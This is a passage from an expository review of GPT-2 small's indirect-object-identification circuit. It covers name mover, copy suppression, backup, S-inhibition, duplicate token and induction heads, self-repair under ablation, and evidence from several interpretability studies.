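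The calculation uses neither the head's attention pattern nor anything at END, so the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers in the real task can't affect it. A high score therefore shows that the head's OV matrix copies names in general, not just indirect objects. However, the score depends only on rank, so a head that copies names weakly can score as high as one that copies them strongly. The score also can't show that a head attends to names. The case for the name movers rests on all three results together. Path patching shows that their output matters, the attention patterns show where they attend, and the copy score shows that they copy a name once they attend to it.

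### Two heads that lower the right name

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, also attend from END to names, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues repeated the copy score with the sign of the OV matrix reversed, so that a head scores high if it strongly lowers that logit. The two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head.

To explain why training would produce heads that work against the right answer, Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model hedge. A language model's training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. In a choice between two names, cutting the preferred name's probability from 99% to 90% raises the loss by about 0.1 if that name is correct and lowers it by about 2.3 if the other name is.

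### Copy suppression on ordinary text

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later showed that head 10.7 does the same thing in text unrelated to indirect objects. It illustrates the mechanism with the prompt "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next because it has already appeared. This prediction enters the head's query at "and", so the head attends back to the earlier "love". Its OV circuit then lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

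On an IOI prompt, the layer 9 name movers write "Mary" at END. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends to "Mary" and lowers its score. This makes the model's prediction worse because the copied word is correct here. The head follows a general rule of suppressing copied words, which usually helps, although on this narrow task it looked as if it were built to favour the wrong name.

McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test its OV and QK circuits. For the OV circuit, they calculated how full attention to each token in the vocabulary would change every logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. For the QK circuit, they used a token's unembedding vector as the query, to represent a confident prediction of that token. The keys were the first MLP layer's outputs for each token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the predicted token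 had the highest attention score in the vocabulary.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might simply match similar vectors. To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues used the first MLP layer's output for the query as well as the keys. The matches were much poorer, which suggests the head does respond to predictions.

They also looked at text from OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training data. In 78.24% of cases where head 10.7 attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. They then sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head most reduced the model's loss. In 80% of the sample, the head attended to an earlier token that was among the model's top ten predictions, and that token's logit was among those the head lowered most.

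To estimate how much of the head's effect this mechanism explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting. From each of those they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They then compared the resulting Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the intact model with the divergence after averaging out the head's direct contribution altogether:

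    effect explained = 1 − (mean KL with only copy suppression kept) / (mean KL with the direct contribution removed)

Together, the two restrictions left 76.9% explained. Restricting only which tokens the head could read from left 95.2% explained, while restricting only what it could write left 81.1%. Most of the unexplained part therefore comes from what the head writes in other directions.

The 76.9% figure covers the head's direct effect on the output, which accounts for most of its effect on the loss. The test takes the head's attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a word in a particular context. A stricter version, which also rebuilt the head's queries from the unembedding vectors of predicted tokens, explained less. The 76.9% result is still much stronger evidence about what a head does than a result on one task, because the test covers the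 whole range of text the model was trained to predict.

McDougall and colleagues also found some support for the hedging idea. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. They note that this could be a side effect, and that the head may have formed because earlier heads copy words too readily. The head may also correct a tendency to repeat the current word, which arises when a model embeds and unembeds with the same matrix. That can't be the whole explanation, because weaker copy suppression also appears in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

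### Removing the name movers

Each class of heads in the IOI circuit has several heads that do similar work. To check that they had found every name mover, Wang and colleagues knocked out the three they had identified, all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching experiment on the damaged model. Heads that had made small positive contributions now contributed the most. The two negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, made a positive contribution. Some of the heads that now helped were S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues picked the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and called them backup name mover heads.

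| Heads | Behaviour before the knockout |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Attend and write much as the name movers do |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and mainly copies it |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" |

Therefore, only half of the eight heads resemble spare name movers. In their main text, Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 as copying the subject of the clause, but in their appendix they report that it writes negatively. They say they did not thoroughly study how the backup heads differ, and that the exact choice of these heads has little effect on the circuit's behavior.

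Heads 9.0 and 9.7 also can't be responding to the loss of the name movers. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and before 10.0, so knocking out the name movers doesn't change the outputs of 9.0 and 9.7. It can change only what later MLP layers and the final normalization do with those outputs. Only six of the eight heads can therefore be backups in the strict sense, where a head changes its output because an earlier one has been knocked out.

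In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backup heads respond as a group. When they removed the three name movers on their own set of IOI prompts, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, and the backup heads' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise kept the logit difference up, they removed the name movers again while holding the backup heads at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

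The backup heads protect the behaviour, but they were already contributing 0.57 before anything was removed. The further loss of 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 increase in their contribution. This suggests that other parts of the model partly compensate when the backup heads can't respond.

### Two ways of compensating

McDougall and colleagues compared the contribution of every later head before and after knocking out the name movers. They defined a head's share of the compensation as the rise in its contribution divided by the total rise across those heads. The two negative name movers accounted for 39% of the compensation, almost all of it through copy suppression. Once the name movers no longer write "Mary", the negative heads have a weaker prediction to suppress, so they lower "Mary" by less.

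The backup heads also compensate for removed name movers, but through the opposite change in attention. When name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to that name more and the backup heads attend to it less. Removing the name movers reverses both changes, so the negative heads subtract less from "Mary" and the backup heads add more.

What the backup heads respond to is less clear. McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points towards "Mary" in the logits, and passed the result to the queries of later heads. Most backup heads behaved much as before, so they must be reacting to something else the name movers write, which McDougall and colleagues did not identify.

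*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) offers a possible explanation. Rushing and Nanda found that backup heads also move names in ordinary text, when nothing has been removed from the model. They think that name movers and backup heads both respond to a signal that a name needs moving, and that the name movers, which come first, move the name and cancel the signal. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. This is consistent with a shared signal, although the experiment also removes everything that the layers in between would have added.

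If that is right, "backup" describes a head's role in one task, not a special type of head. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that compensation is a relationship that exists in the intact model and that an ablation only exposes it. A knockout can't test this because it shows a head's behaviour only with the signal fully present or fully absent, so a head that switches on at a threshold would look the same as one that responds gradually.

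Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They paired IOI prompts that differ only in having the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9 gradually from one prompt's values towards the other's. At each step they measured how much every later head contributed to the right answer. They fitted a straight line:

    contribution of head r = own_r + γ_r × λ

Here λ is 1 when the name movers have their normal outputs, 0 halfway between the two prompts, and −1 when the outputs are fully swapped. A negative γ means a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

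Of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test in layers 10 and 11, seven followed the line closely, all with a negative γ. Head 10.7 had by far the most negative, at −0.89, followed by head 11.2 at −0.13. For two of the backup heads, 10.1 and 10.6, γ was too close to zero to distinguish from no response. Head 11.10 had a curved response, which they traced to head 10.7. Head 11.10 receives the name movers' signal largely through 10.7, and its response became a straight line once they controlled 10.7 as well.

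These results count against a sudden switch. They don't show that the response is exactly linear, because Ahmad and colleagues tested the line on held-out values that lay between those used to fit it. The IOI test also covers only ten heads in one small model. Ahmad and colleagues list one of the seven heads that passed, 11.6, as a backup head, but it is not among Wang and colleagues' eight.

### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

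Researchers now call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues had asked whether it occurs outside their task, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found it in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. To gauge each attention layer's importance on a prompt, they measured both the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer and the fall in that logit under resample ablation.

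For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the second number was smaller than the first. It should usually be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, layer 20 contributed much more after they replaced the output of attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

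MLP layers also contributed to the compensation. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that supported the answer was removed. This resembles copy suppression by an MLP. Compensation was strongest and most predictable in the middle layers, where the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the layer's direct contribution explained 92% of the variance in compensation for its loss.

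Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead and used a million tokens of the general text on which the Pythia models had trained. They defined self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

    self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

For example, suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

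Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it was negligible, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all of it. They traced part of it to individual MLP neurons that normally oppose a head and do so less when it is removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved also change with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens examined.

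Self-repair may also weaken as models grow. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) took six Pythia models and removed the heads that retrieve the right name on IOI prompts. They compared the models where the removed heads had been contributing 0.5 to the logit difference. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, made up for the full loss and ended about 0.05 above its original score. The largest, with 12 billion, lost about 0.38 of the 0.5.

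In the smallest model, copy-suppression heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, so there was a lot of suppression to release. In the largest, they lowered it by only 0.2. The other attention heads also responded less in the largest model. In the smallest model, their response offset about 80% of what remained after the release of suppression, compared with about 9% in the largest. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in OPT, another model family. The 5% drop in GPT-2 small may therefore be a poor guide to larger models, at least on this task.

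### The part played by layer normalization

Some self-repair happens without any head or neuron responding. In Pythia-1B, attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no head or MLP comes after the last attention layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for heads in that layer. The only later step that can respond is the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to the stream's length.

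Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, which enlarges everything that is left. For a head in the last layer of such a model, the change in the correct token's logit is

    Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the factor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component's output has changed. A small change in scale can have this effect because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution.

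Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because they capped each token's value between 0 and 100% to stop extreme cases from dominating. They also sometimes describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation.

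Rescaling should matter less in the IOI task, because researchers measure a difference between two logits. Enlarging a logit difference of 3.56 by 2% adds only 0.07. Consistent with this, when Gong and colleagues kept the normalization factors at their original values, the backup heads still showed about 80% of their earlier growth in importance. In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads and found 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the net response of all other heads and MLP layers for 0.51, and normalization for the remaining 0.14 or so.

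Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained even less in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined on a task where the models judged statements true or false. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's result, because Ahmad and colleagues didn't delete a component's output but replaced it with its output on a matched prompt, and that doesn't necessarily reduce the residual stream's norm.

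### Whether dropout explains self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Training this way would favor models with heads that can stand in for others.

Dropout can't be the general explanation. DeepMind trained its 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model without dropout, and the model still showed the Hydra effect. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, yet they show both copy suppression and self-repair, and IOI performance recovered completely in the smallest one that Gupta and colleagues tested. McGrath and colleagues conclude that they have disproved the dropout hypothesis, but dropout might still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training matching models with and without dropout.

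The alternatives are still speculative. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break parts of a network, which would reward models that can cope with the damage. Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining errors. If a head is missing, later layers have more error to correct. They found some support in heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as though the correction had already been made. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired in this way, which counts against the hypothesis.

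Self-repair could also be a by-product of how models normally work. Copy suppression and rescaling both operate on every ordinary prompt, and neither depends on detecting damage. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in five of seven model families, where each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions.

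### What an ablation can show about importance

Because of self-repair, a small drop after an ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. The drop measures what the model loses after downstream components have adjusted, not what the ablated component originally contributed. Judged by the 5% drop alone, the three name movers would look almost irrelevant to the task, even though they write most of the answer.

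The opposite error is also possible, because a backup head that has a large effect once the name movers are gone may have done little in the intact model. Testing heads one at a time hides this redundancy. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

They also proved that measurements on the intact model can't always reveal a backup. A head that is idle until another head fails can have the same activations, gradients and ablation effect as a head that never matters. In GPT-2 small, they ranked heads by how much the effect of removing each one grew after the name movers were removed. This ranking placed a random one of the eight backup heads above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking based on the intact model.

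The problem is manageable for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that circuit analysis usually only requires deciding whether a component matters, and a few components tend to matter far more than the rest. An important head will still stand out even if repair hides half of its effect. Researchers are more likely to miss borderline heads, and heads in narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be almost complete.

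Researchers can also design experiments to limit the problem. Comparing a head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it shows how much the rest of the model compensates, although late MLP layers may undo part of a direct contribution even when no head has been removed. Path patching to the logits holds the other heads fixed, so it identified the name movers even though knocking them out barely changed the result. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the normalization factors, so that a change in the length of the residual stream isn't mistaken for a response by the model.

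## Heads that detect the repeated name and block it

The name movers copy whichever name they attend to, so the model's choice of Mary over John depends on their attention. Wang and colleagues traced further back to find the heads that control that attention, and then the heads that send information to those heads.

### Four heads that redirect the name movers

An earlier head can affect a name mover through its values, keys or queries. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers seem to copy the token they attend to. They also expected the keys to matter little. Attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the residual stream at "Mary" and the first "John" can't contain the fact that "John" comes up again. The residual stream at END, where the name movers' queries come from, can contain it.

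They therefore path patched from every earlier head into the name movers' queries, taking the replacement outputs from the ABC prompts. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly reduced the logit difference. When they patched all four together, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They called these four the S-inhibition heads because, in the intact model, the heads reduce attention to the subject.

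The formula for attention scores shows how this can work. The stream at END is a sum, so if we treat the layer normalization factor as fixed, an S-inhibition head that writes a vector s there adds its own term to the name mover's score for each source position j:

    change in score(END, j) = sᵀ W_QK x_j

Suppose that without the S-inhibition heads, a name mover gives both names a score of 2 and splits its attention evenly between them. If the S-inhibition heads together subtract 2 from the score for "John" and leave the score for "Mary" unchanged, the attention weights become 0.88 for "Mary" and 0.12 for "John". The name mover's own parameters haven't changed, and it still copies names as before.

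Attention weights alone can't show whether the heads lower John's score or raise Mary's, because the softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. The name "S-inhibition" implies that they lower John's. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later found that when the subject is the first of the two names, the heads work partly by raising attention to the other name.

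### The token signal and the position signal

At END, the S-inhibition heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, so they probably pass on information about the second "John". Wang and colleagues found that they pass on two signals. The token signal is the identity of the repeated name, and it makes the name movers attend less to "John" wherever it appears. The position signal indicates where the name first appeared, and it makes the name movers attend less to that position, whatever name is there.

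On an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals steer the name movers away from the same word. To separate them, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered prompts, inserted the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads into a run on the original prompt, and let the rest of the model respond. They used this form of activation patching instead of path patching because the later name movers, backup heads and negative heads react to the earlier ones, and freezing those heads would have hidden the reactions.

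Suppose the names in the original prompt are Mary, John and John. In an altered prompt with the names John, Mary and John, the repeated name is the same but comes first. When the heads' outputs from the altered prompt replace those in the original run, the token signal still steers the name movers away from "John", but the position signal steers them away from the first name, which is "Mary" in the original prompt.

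Wang and colleagues built six datasets from three changes: swapping the two names in the opening clause, changing which of them the sentence repeats, and replacing both names with random ones. They coded the position signal, S_pos, as 1 if it matched the original prompt and −1 if it was inverted. The token signal, S_tok, was 1 if it matched, −1 if it was the other name and 0 if it was a random name. They then approximated the logit difference as

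    logit difference ≈ 2.31 S_pos + 0.99 S_tok

| Names in the altered prompt | S_pos | S_tok | Measured logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John, John (unaltered) | 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Alice, Bob, Bob | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| John, Mary, Mary | 1 | −1 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| John, Mary, John | −1 | 1 | −0.99 | −1.32 |
| Bob, Alice, Bob | −1 | 0 | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| Mary, John, Mary | −1 | −1 | −3.16 | −3.30 |

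In two rows the signals conflict, and the model follows the position signal both times. With the names John, Mary and Mary, it still prefers "Mary" by 1.77, although the token signal points away from that name. With John, Mary and John, it prefers "John" by 0.99, although the token signal is correct. When both signals are inverted, the model's preference is almost equal and opposite to the baseline, because the name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it.

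The formula assumes that the two effects add, and the measurements roughly support this. Inverting the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.54 when the token signal is correct, 4.41 when it is random and 4.93 when it is inverted. The formula gives 4.62 in all three cases. The average gap between the formula and the measurements is 0.28, or about 8% of the baseline (Wang and colleagues put it at 7%).

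However, the measured value is higher than the formula's prediction in every row, which wouldn't happen if the errors were random noise. Adding a constant of 0.28 to the formula would reduce the average gap to 0.10. It would represent a small preference for "Mary" that doesn't depend on what the S-inhibition heads write.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on its own prompts without the random names. Its best fit was

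    logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005 S_pos + 0.768 S_tok

The position signal again has more than twice the effect of the token signal, so the main result holds up. The constant is close to zero this time, so the extra preference for "Mary" may be specific to the original data.

*MIB* also tested whether different heads carry the two signals. If some of the four heads carried only position, replacing their outputs should change the logit difference by only the position term. The best match for position was the set 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, with a mean squared error of 2.45. The benchmark assigns the token signal to head 8.10, but head 7.9 alone had a marginally lower error (2.80 against 2.82). These are typical errors of about 1.6 or 1.7 logits, on a task where the formula predicts a total of 2.8. The evidence that the two signals are cleanly split between heads is therefore weak.

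### Relative, not absolute, position

A position signal could encode S1's absolute position, such as "the fourth token", or its position relative to something else. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer opening and patching them into the original prompt. The longer opening moves all the names later but keeps the distance between S1 and S2 the same. If the heads had encoded absolute position, the patch would have directed the name movers to the wrong token. Instead, the logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 before patching to 3.57 after.

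This is good evidence against a signal based on absolute position. Wang and colleagues expected most of the signal to be the distance from S2 back to S1, but the test doesn't establish that. A longer opening preserves both that distance and the order of the two names, so a signal that marked only whether the repeated name came first or second would have given the same result. The other experiments can't separate the two possibilities either, because moving "John" from second place to first also moves it further from S2.

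Wang and colleagues say they don't fully know what either signal consists of. Merullo and colleagues later found that scaling a single component of one S-inhibition head's output is enough to switch a name mover's attention from one name to the other.

### Heads that find the first mention

The S-inhibition heads write information about the position of S1 but attend mainly to S2. Some earlier head must therefore have moved that information to S2, where the S-inhibition heads read it through their values. Wang and colleagues path patched from each head at S2 into the S-inhibition heads' values and found four heads with a significant effect on the logit difference.

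Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from S2 back to S1. Wang and colleagues called them duplicate token heads and proposed that each one finds an earlier copy of the current token and writes that copy's position. This takes only one attention layer, since the query for "John" just has to match the key for another "John", and head 0.1 is indeed in the model's first layer. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from S2 to the token after S1 ("went" in the example), as induction heads do.

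To check that these four heads supply the position signal, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts where the position signal was altered. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Patching from prompts with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

The four heads therefore supply the position signal but almost none of the token signal. The token signal most likely comes from the residual stream at S2, which starts out as the embedding of "John". An S-inhibition head that attends to S2 could copy the name from there without input from the four heads.

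The S-inhibition heads' queries showed no significant effect in these experiments, but their keys showed a smaller one, through three more heads:

- **Head 0.10** attends from S2 to S1, but it also gives noticeable attention to the tokens in between. In ordinary web text it mostly attends to the current token. If that token is a name that has already appeared, it attends to the earlier mention.
- **Head 5.9** attends to the token after S1 and also to tokens before S1.
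- **Head 5.8** attends to the token after S1 more than to any other except the first token of the text, but the weight is below 0.1.

Wang and colleagues called these a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and two "fuzzy" induction heads. They guess that the three heads amplify the position signal that the others write by changing the keys at S2. The two main duplicate token heads also act through the keys, but in the opposite direction, and Wang and colleagues don't explain why.

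They also say they don't understand the S-inhibition heads' attention patterns. IOI prompts repeat only one name, so a head that attended to any repeated name would behave correctly on them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) examined prompts that repeat both names. Heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.10 still attended more to the second mention of the subject, while the fourth head, 8.6, attended about equally to the two repeats. Detecting a repeat could explain where 8.6 attends, but the other three must also respond to something that distinguishes the subject from the recipient.

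### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If token A was followed by token B, and A appears again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. It does this whatever A and B are, so it doesn't rely on a memorized list of words that go together.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in attention-only models with two layers. The heads need a partner in an earlier layer, called a previous token head. On the pattern A B … A, the two work as follows:

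1. At B, the previous token head attends one position back and writes the identity of A into the stream. The stream at B now holds both "this token is B" and "the token before this was A".
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head's keys read the part of the stream that the previous token head wrote. The key at B therefore represents A, not B, and it matches the query.
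4. The induction head attends to B. Its OV circuit copies B, which raises B's logit as the next token.

The shift by one position happens in the keys, so this is key composition. If W_OV^prev is the previous token head's OV matrix and x_j−1 is the stream at the position before j, the induction head's attention score gains the term

    x_iᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev x_j−1

This term compares the current token with the token before each source. It is large where the two are the same, if the product W_QK W_OV^prev works as a matching matrix. If the current token has not appeared before, nothing matches, and the head attends to the first token in the text and has little effect.

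A one-layer model can't do this because it has no earlier head to shift the keys. It can copy a word that appeared earlier, but only to places where general statistics make that word plausible. An induction head uses what followed the current token the last time it appeared, which allows much more confident predictions.

Elhage and colleagues tested the account on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so heads couldn't rely on which words normally follow which. The induction heads still attended to the token that would come next. The researchers also examined the weights and found that in all the induction heads, both the matching term and the OV circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues, which they took as a sign that a matrix maps tokens to themselves. They had chosen these heads partly for their large composition terms, but a large term needn't have positive eigenvalues, so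 the check wasn't circular.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned the random-token test into a definition of induction heads that doesn't require reading the weights. On repeated random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

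### Testing the GPT-2 heads on random tokens

Wang and colleagues applied this kind of test to the heads they had found. They gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, and measured where each of the 144 heads attended:

| Average attention from a token to | Heads from the circuit | Rank among all heads |
|---|---|---|
| Its earlier copy | 0.1, 3.0 | Both in the top three |
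| The token after its earlier copy | 5.5, 6.9 | Both in the top five |
| The token just before it | 2.2, 4.11 | Top two |

Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are the previous token heads. Wang and colleagues found them by path patching into the induction heads' keys at the token after S1, where a previous token head should act under this mechanism. The random-token result separately confirms their role, because that test uses no names or sentences.

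The evidence for copying is weaker. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the 20 heads that contribute most to the correct next token on the repeated sequences, but most of the name movers and backup name movers also contribute to it, so copying doesn't distinguish the induction heads. Head 0.10 doesn't stand out in the test for duplicate token heads, which is consistent with its tendency to detect repeated names in particular.

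GPT-2 may also build induction heads another way, through a "pointer arithmetic" mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of. This is possible because GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream. An earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and copies its position embedding to the current position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to the token after the previous copy. This is query composition, and the earlier head would behave just like a duplicate token head.

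Wang and colleagues looked for this mechanism by path patching into the induction heads' queries at S2 and found no significant effect. The induction heads therefore seem to rely on their keys in this task.

### When induction heads form during training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, which they defined as the model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this as the drop in prediction loss from the 50th token to the 500th, in 34 models saved at many stages of training.

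In every model with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats in a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. A gap of 0.4 nats means the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss showed a small bump there. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such change.

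Most of the predictions that changed involved repeated text. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became much better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearances. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, and an induction head would predict "Dursley" again.

Two events at the same time needn't be cause and effect, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head's key at position j mixes in the key from the position before:

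    new key_j = σ(α) key_j + (1 − σ(α)) key_j−1

The model learns α for each head, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This mixing replaces the function of a previous token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump in in-context learning, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

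The evidence is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models and only 15 snapshots for some of those, so the two changes could look simultaneous even if they weren't. They also raised the possibility that the changes share a cause, since the window may be when models first learn to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as one of several results. The gap of 0.4 nats stays constant for the rest of training, but the mechanisms behind it could change.

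Induction heads in large models can do more than repeat text. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that met the strict definition of an induction head on random tokens but also matched words across English, French and German. Another such head matched lines of text that followed the same abstract template, giving about 65% of its attention to the correct positions. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute widely to in-context learning, but they don't show how much of it the heads account for.

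Later studies of small transformers support a causal link on simple tasks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer model had to label an item from labelled examples earlier in the sequence. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen. Then its accuracy jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second-layer heads were producing the answers.

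*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced the training of a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which grew large. Those three make up an induction head, and their growth drove the fall in loss. When training could change only those three, the head formed just as well and slightly sooner. But both tasks practically require induction, so neither study settles how much in-context learning comes from induction heads in a model trained on ordinary text.

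### An induction head used as a pointer

In the Mary-and-John sentence, the S-inhibition heads use the output of induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 at S2 as information about where the first "John" was. If the induction heads did only what the standard account describes, with "John" as A and "went" as B, they would attend from the second "John" to "went" and predict that "went" comes next. That prediction would not help at END, where the model has to choose a name.

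This surprised Wang and colleagues, who concluded that a component's main known function doesn't always reveal what it contributes to a particular task. They also took it as an example of heads communicating by pointer, where one head passes on the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

They did not investigate how an induction head writes a pointer. One possible explanation lies in the prompts. In "Mary and John went", the word after "John" is "went", but in "John and Mary went" it is "and". An induction head that simply copied that word to S2 would therefore distinguish the two orders. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* later interpreted the position signal similarly, as a record of whether the name came before or after "and".

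Wang and colleagues list several checks they did not have time to run. For the duplicate token heads, they did not test whether the QK matrix responds to two identical token embeddings, or whether the OV matrix copies position embeddings. For the induction heads, they did not use the weights to confirm copying and key composition, as Elhage and colleagues had done in the two-layer models.

The evidence is therefore more complete for some heads in the circuit than for others. A calculation from the OV matrix shows what the name movers write. For the duplicate token and induction heads, patching shows that their output carries the position signal, and the random-token tests show where they attend, but neither method shows how the weights turn a match into a position.

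### The whole circuit on one sentence

Wang and colleagues present the circuit as a version of a simple procedure that discards the repeated name, but no head in it lists the names or detects that "Mary" appears only once. The S-inhibition heads pass the name movers information only about "John", and the name movers attend to "Mary" largely because "John" has been ruled out.

| Class | Heads | Where they write | Where they mainly attend |
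|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | The token after S1 | S1 |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | The token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | IO, S1 or S2, depending on the head |

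The circuit includes each of its 26 heads only at the token position where that head matters for the task. These head-position pairs make up 1.1% of all such pairs in the model.

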